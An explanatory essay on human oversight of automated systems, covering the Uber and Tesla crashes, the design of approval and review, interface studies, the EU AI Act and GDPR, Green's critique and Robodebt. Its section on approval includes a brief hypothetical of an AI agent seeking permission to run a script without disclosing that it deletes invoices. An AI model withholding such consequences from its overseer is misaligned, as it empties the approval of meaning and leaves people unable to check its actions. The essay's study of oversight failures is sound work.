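It is harder to say whether she looked away because she lacked self-control or because she lacked fitting intentions. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Sterz and colleagues say that carelessness learned from a long run of good results could count as a failure of either condition. But video shows that she put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began. Boredom on the road can't explain that decision, so she probably already lacked fitting intentions when she set off.

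Uber had reason to expect such behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers could watch recordings from a camera facing the operator, but Uber said they spot-checked them infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash.

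Uber's Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Reviewing five minutes of video per operator each week would have taken each supervisor about 80 minutes. If the operator's behaviour that night was typical, five minutes would probably have revealed the problem. The managers had the power to intervene and an easy way to get the information they needed, so it is difficult to blame the technology for their failure.

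Uber had removed two other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. Although supervising the first person had not been the second person's main job, a colleague in the next seat would very likely have noticed the first watching a television programme.

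The other protection was Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might have been worse. After the crash, engineers resolved both conflicts by changing the radar frequency and setting which braking command took priority.

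When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's safety systems on and removed the one-second delay. It also reduced the top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The four conditions describe one supervisor at a time, so an investigator who applied them only to the operator would miss most of these factors.

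### The Tesla crash near Williston

Uber's operator was a trained employee. The driver who died near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S. He had no manager to check on him, so the only supervision came from the car.

Press reports said the system had not distinguished the white side of a truck from the sky. The car did not slow down, sound its collision warning or activate its emergency brakes. The driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, so he had causal power. But according to the NTSB findings quoted by Raji and Dobbe, he relied too heavily on the system and did not understand its limits, which means he lacked some of the knowledge he needed.

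Autopilot was supposed to keep the driver involved by monitoring how he interacted with the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that this "was not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement". One likely reason is that a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere. Uber's camera could have shown where the operator was looking if anyone had watched the recordings.

Raji and Dobbe describe the driver as "bewildered and terrified" and unprepared to act. If he never saw the truck, he would not have been terrified by it. The NTSB findings they quote don't support the description either, since those findings are about how he had used Autopilot and how the car had monitored him.

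Raji and Dobbe emphasize how people engaged with the safety features, which fits Uber's unused recordings better than it fits Tesla. Monitoring a driver's attention is a technical function, and the NTSB found that Tesla's method did it badly. A better sensor might have helped even if the driver's beliefs about Autopilot had stayed the same.

### Approving, stopping and reviewing

People supervise software as well as cars, and when they get involved affects which of the four conditions is most at risk. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification of oversight by Baum and Laux. In some arrangements, the system cannot finish a step until a person approves it. In others, it runs by itself, and a person can limit in advance what it may do, or correct it during or after the work.

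Requiring approval, which seems the safest of these because nothing happens without the person's consent, can still fail. Faas and colleagues argue that she provides no oversight if she routinely approves every request. She may also lack the information she needs to judge a request. For example, an AI agent tidying a company's files might ask an employee for permission to run a script. If the agent doesn't tell her that the script will delete last year's invoices, she has no reason to refuse.

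Someone who watches an agent work can step in without approving each action, but only if she is fast enough. If the agent deletes 20 files a second and she needs half a minute to notice and reach the stop button, 600 files will be gone even though the button works. To make her oversight effective, the company would have to slow the agent down or make its actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month.

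Reviewing an agent's actions afterward lets one person cover far more work, because she can choose what to read. It suits mistakes that someone can still correct. A reviewer who reads the agent's logs every Friday can have a badly worded letter rewritten, but she can't undo the disclosure of a patient's records on Monday. The company therefore has to decide which actions are too harmful to wait for review, and either block them or require approval first.

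Remote supervisors face a different difficulty when one team serves a whole fleet. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing automated vehicles who finds the work so uneventful that her attention drifts. The job can suddenly become impossible if many vehicles need help at once.

Suppose eight people answer requests from driverless taxis, and each request takes a minute. On an ordinary day the staff are often idle. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and for ten minutes 20 taxis a minute stop at junctions and request confirmation that it is safe to go. The staff can answer only eight a minute, so after ten minutes 120 taxis are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. Each member of staff can fully supervise the taxi she is handling, but nobody is supervising the ones in the queue, which may be blocking the road.

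Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many people a company needs. Hiring enough staff for the worst ten minutes of the year would be expensive, and most of them would have little to do the rest of the time. The company could instead design the taxis to handle dark traffic lights without help, or at least to pull over before requesting it.

### What interface design can improve

Some of these problems come from the screen a supervisor uses. After the experts in the 2025 workshops had checked an AI's grading of student tests, Faas and colleagues asked them to design a better interface on paper, in four groups of three. One expert said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

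Two of the four groups left out the usual buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and included only one for finishing the task. Without an "accept" button on every test, the supervisor has less reason to think she must judge each one. All the groups added ways to sort or group the answers. Some wanted the AI to show how confident it was, so they could start where it most needed help. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

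The workshops also showed that a supervisor's intentions can affect which errors she looks for. One participant concentrated on tests with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another wanted to prevent AI errors from making students fail, thought that too many points did them no harm, and had a better experience than others in the group. A supervisor with this second approach would catch harsh grades and let generous ones through, which would bias the grading in students' favor.

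The groups never tested their paper designs, and some of the ideas could do harm. For example, several participants wanted to talk to the AI as if it were a colleague. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like assistant may make supervisors feel more connected to it but may also bias them.

In the 2026 study, eight tutors supervised a chatbot that helped 159 university students with statistics exercises. Over three months, each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on the chatbot's behaviour. The students produced 2,493 interactions, far more than the tutors could have followed live.

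For the first two months, the tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The comments had not yet changed the chatbot, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before students saw any changes based on them. This precaution was sensible, but it left the tutors without causal power over the system they were supervising.

In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the chatbot's standing instructions.

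| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Seven tutors valued the control it gave them |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback on the tutors' comments | Useful, but tutors wanted it more often |
| Button to save a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors used it to respond to specific errors; students couldn't reply |
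| Revised chatbot instructions | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but happened only once |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported feeling more competent at the task, and the eighth reported no change. They still doubted that their comments mattered. Most also rated the task as equally sociable or less sociable than before, even though they praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made them more aware of how little contact they had with students.

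This is modest evidence about interfaces, because the tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, there was no comparison group, and all the changes came at once, near the end of term. The study also recorded how tutors experienced the work, not how many of the chatbot's errors they caught. Supervisors can enjoy a task more without doing it better, and if a filter lets them choose the most interesting conversations, they could end up reviewing fewer of the most harmful ones.

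The tutors also had no agreed standard for the chatbot's behaviour. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show supervisors where they disagree and help them discuss it, but Faas and colleagues argue that it cannot settle which of them is right. The teaching team had to decide, for instance, how much of a solution a hint may give away. Until it did, two careful tutors could read the same conversation and ask for opposite changes.

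## Do laws that require human oversight work?

A supervisor's ability to correct an AI system depends on choices other people make, such as how many cases she must review and whether her screen lets her change a result. Many governments now regulate some of those choices. It is too early to judge the most detailed of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, by its results, because its main oversight duties do not apply until December 2027. A clear weakness of older, looser rules is that an organisation may be able to satisfy them by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends.

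### What the AI Act requires

The Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

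- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse a particular output
- stop the system safely.

The nurse in the invented emergency department could not override the old man's score, so a tool like hers would probably fail this test.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, border control and asylum if requiring this would be disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm.

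The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A bank could therefore give a trained officer full authority over loan decisions but assign her 400 applications a day, or one every 72 seconds of an eight-hour day. A regulator or court would have to decide whether she had the "necessary support".

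Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and so does too little about the design and workplace conditions that cause automation bias. They also expect the Act's oversight duty to be hard to enforce. One difficulty is that when an officer approves a wrong recommendation, the record doesn't show whether she trusted it blindly or checked it carefully and made the same mistake.

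### When the duties apply

Many of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, lists a later deadline for some public bodies.

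| High-risk system | Duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or machine | From 2 August 2028 |
| Certain systems used by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Act covers most systems already in use when its duties begin only if their design later changes significantly, according to the provision reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to an identical tool released a month or two later. The exemption also gives the older tool's owner a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the tool safer.

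### Approving decisions and correcting them

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, instead gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux (2026) explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* why this right may protect people less than it appears to.

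Baum and Laux distinguish between a person whose action is necessary for every decision and one who can step in to correct a process that otherwise runs without her. Suppose one benefits office sends a letter stopping someone's payments only after a clerk approves it, while another sends each letter at 5 p.m. unless a clerk blocks it. If both clerks are off sick, the first office sends no letters and the second sends them all. Baum and Laux compare the approving clerk to a gate and the blocking clerk to a switch.

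Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, but a clerk who approves every letter without reading it would still seem to meet that requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux take to mean that the overseer is prepared and able to intervene. On their view, a well-prepared clerk who can block letters may protect people better than one who must approve every letter but reads none of them.

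They define oversight as corrective, but the lawmakers behind the AI Act evidently regarded compulsory approval as a form of oversight too. Under the Act's rule on biometric matches, the deployer cannot act until two people have confirmed the match. The distinction between correction and approval is still useful, because a compulsory approval doesn't prove that anyone has checked the decision.

One person may have both roles, such as a clerk who approves letters and is also responsible for noticing if the system is unfair. Baum and Laux warn that she may be too involved in the process to judge it. They suggest that someone more independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

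Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate a score and an employee of another firm make the formal decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision. The ruling makes this kind of avoidance harder, but it does not specify how carefully a human reviewer has to check.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

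*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computers, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them, and that presenting it as a safeguard lets governments keep using faulty systems and avoid blame for the harm.

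Green supports his claim about checking with research on police in London, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom a risk assessment tool had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight do not define it, and Green finds little evidence that explanations or training make people reliable checkers.

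The findings on judges are harder to interpret than those on the police. A facial match is either right or wrong, but Green notes that a risk score leaves out some of what a judge must consider, so a judge who departs from the score has not necessarily made a mistake. The racial difference is more troubling, though other facts about the cases might explain some of it.

Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that lawmakers should not assume oversight works until someone has tested it.

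Some European guidance tries to identify real oversight by how often people disagree with the system. Green objects that this rewards overrides whether or not they are right. If a system gets 980 of 1,000 decisions right and a reviewer must override 50, she will overturn 30 correct decisions even if she catches all 20 errors.

### Does oversight protect bad systems?

Green's best example of oversight giving false comfort is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

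Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if they do change sentences, the doubts about their quality still matter. But a court can allow scores to influence sentences in general and find that one made no difference in a particular case, so the reasoning is less contradictory than he suggests. His argument that the court should have examined the tool more closely is stronger, because the tool's errors matter whenever a score changes a sentence.

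These examples do not show that governments would have rejected the tools if they could not promise human oversight. Some might have bought them anyway, with fewer safeguards. The objection is also weaker against a law that does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system meets the Act's other requirements, so a provider cannot lawfully use a human reviewer to make up for failing to meet those requirements.

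Green adds that even perfect checking would not make an unjust use acceptable. For example, someone who opposes police facial recognition as a form of surveillance would still oppose it if officers caught every false match. This argument depends on a moral judgement about the use, which experiments on checking cannot settle.

### When people must ask for a review

Many laws let people request human review after an automated decision. Green objects that people must make this request after the harm has begun, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so.

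Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used rule-based automation rather than machine learning, illustrates the problem. From 2016, the government used it on a large scale to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program took someone's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her A$26,000 over the whole year and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. It could then calculate a debt she did not owe.

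Before Robodebt, staff had investigated such differences, for example by contacting employers. Under the scheme, the person usually had to disprove the debt. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but kept using the method until 2019. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

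The tribunal could set aside the debts of people who appealed, but the program kept running for everyone else. Someone also needed the authority and the will to stop it.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the researcher M. C. Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for situations where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The phrase refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. The operator's reputation suffers in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

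Green sees this pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

That error rate is a reason to blame both the officers and their managers, because an officer who knew it had every reason to look for other evidence before making an arrest, and a chief who knew it could have predicted that some officers would not. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

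The idea fits the Uber crash in Tempe less well. The operator had not been watching the road, so she was more than a scapegoat, but Uber's weak supervision also contributed. Investigators can blame an operator for what she could have prevented and still ask who gave her the job, under what conditions, and with what supervision.

### Making agencies justify a system first

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, then consider how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green recommends the following division of work.

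| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Researchers would normally test the combination with members of the public first, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar process, in which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

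This would have exposed some of the failures described in earlier sections. For example, an agency in Idaho's position would have found in a trial that its reviewers did not feel able to question a result.

Gathering this evidence could be expensive, however. Suppose officials make mistakes in 10 per cent of cases when working alone and 8 per cent when using the tool. To detect that improvement with 80 per cent power at 5 per cent significance, a study would need about 3,200 cases in each group. The study would need more if each official decided many cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. A small agency could share a study with others, but Green notes that officials' responses also depend on local conditions.

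The proposal also requires evidence to justify using an algorithm, but lets the existing human process continue without a similar test. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials, so this could keep a worse system in place. An agency could avoid this by measuring the errors and biases of its current decisions in the same study. Public approval does not guarantee a good choice, since voters and councillors may support a system that treats an unpopular group badly.

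Green does not test the proposal in practice. The proposal is a reasonable response to untested oversight, but nobody yet knows whether agencies that followed it would make better decisions.

### What would show that oversight works?

In a framework from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. That is a better test for regulators than whether a person was present. The framework also distinguishes checking individual outputs from working on the whole system, such as by finding patterns of error and retraining the model, and from enforcing rules and contracts. Under Robodebt, the tribunal corrected individual debts, but nobody with authority over the whole system stopped it in time.

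One framework for human oversight includes a form for recording who oversees a system, what information they get and what they can do. A trial of the form on a hiring system revealed that two people formally responsible for oversight might each leave the job to the other. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match could create the same problem. The trials did not measure whether the form reduced harm.

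Paperwork does not prove that human oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence that they have assigned oversight. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that regulators can observe procedures, such as who received training, but not whether anyone can correct the system in practice. He also reports that, under draft European Commission guidance, adding a person who cannot overturn a system's output does not stop the system from counting as high-risk.

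Bauer is too pessimistic about what regulators can observe. An inspector could ask a reviewer to override a result and see whether the change takes effect. If the system logs how long the reviewer spends on each case, the inspector could check that too. The inspector could also give the reviewer cases with known answers, including some that the system gets wrong.

If errors are rare, six months of logs may contain too few to show how well a reviewer catches them. An inspector could add 50 known errors to the outputs she reviews. If she caught 30, the inspector could estimate that she catches between 46 and 74 per cent of such errors. The test should also include correct outputs, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

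Such a test would still not show how much harm the reviewer prevents. The inspector would also need to know how often the system makes serious errors in real use, whether corrections arrive in time, and how much harm the reviewer's own mistakes cause. The answers could change after an update, so the deployer would have to repeat the test.

Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal requirements are difficult to turn into measurable criteria, and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. No authority can enforce Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act against high-risk systems before December 2027, so there is no enforcement record to show whether they work. Providers and deployers could run tests like these before then, while they can still change the system or the reviewer's job without breaking the law.
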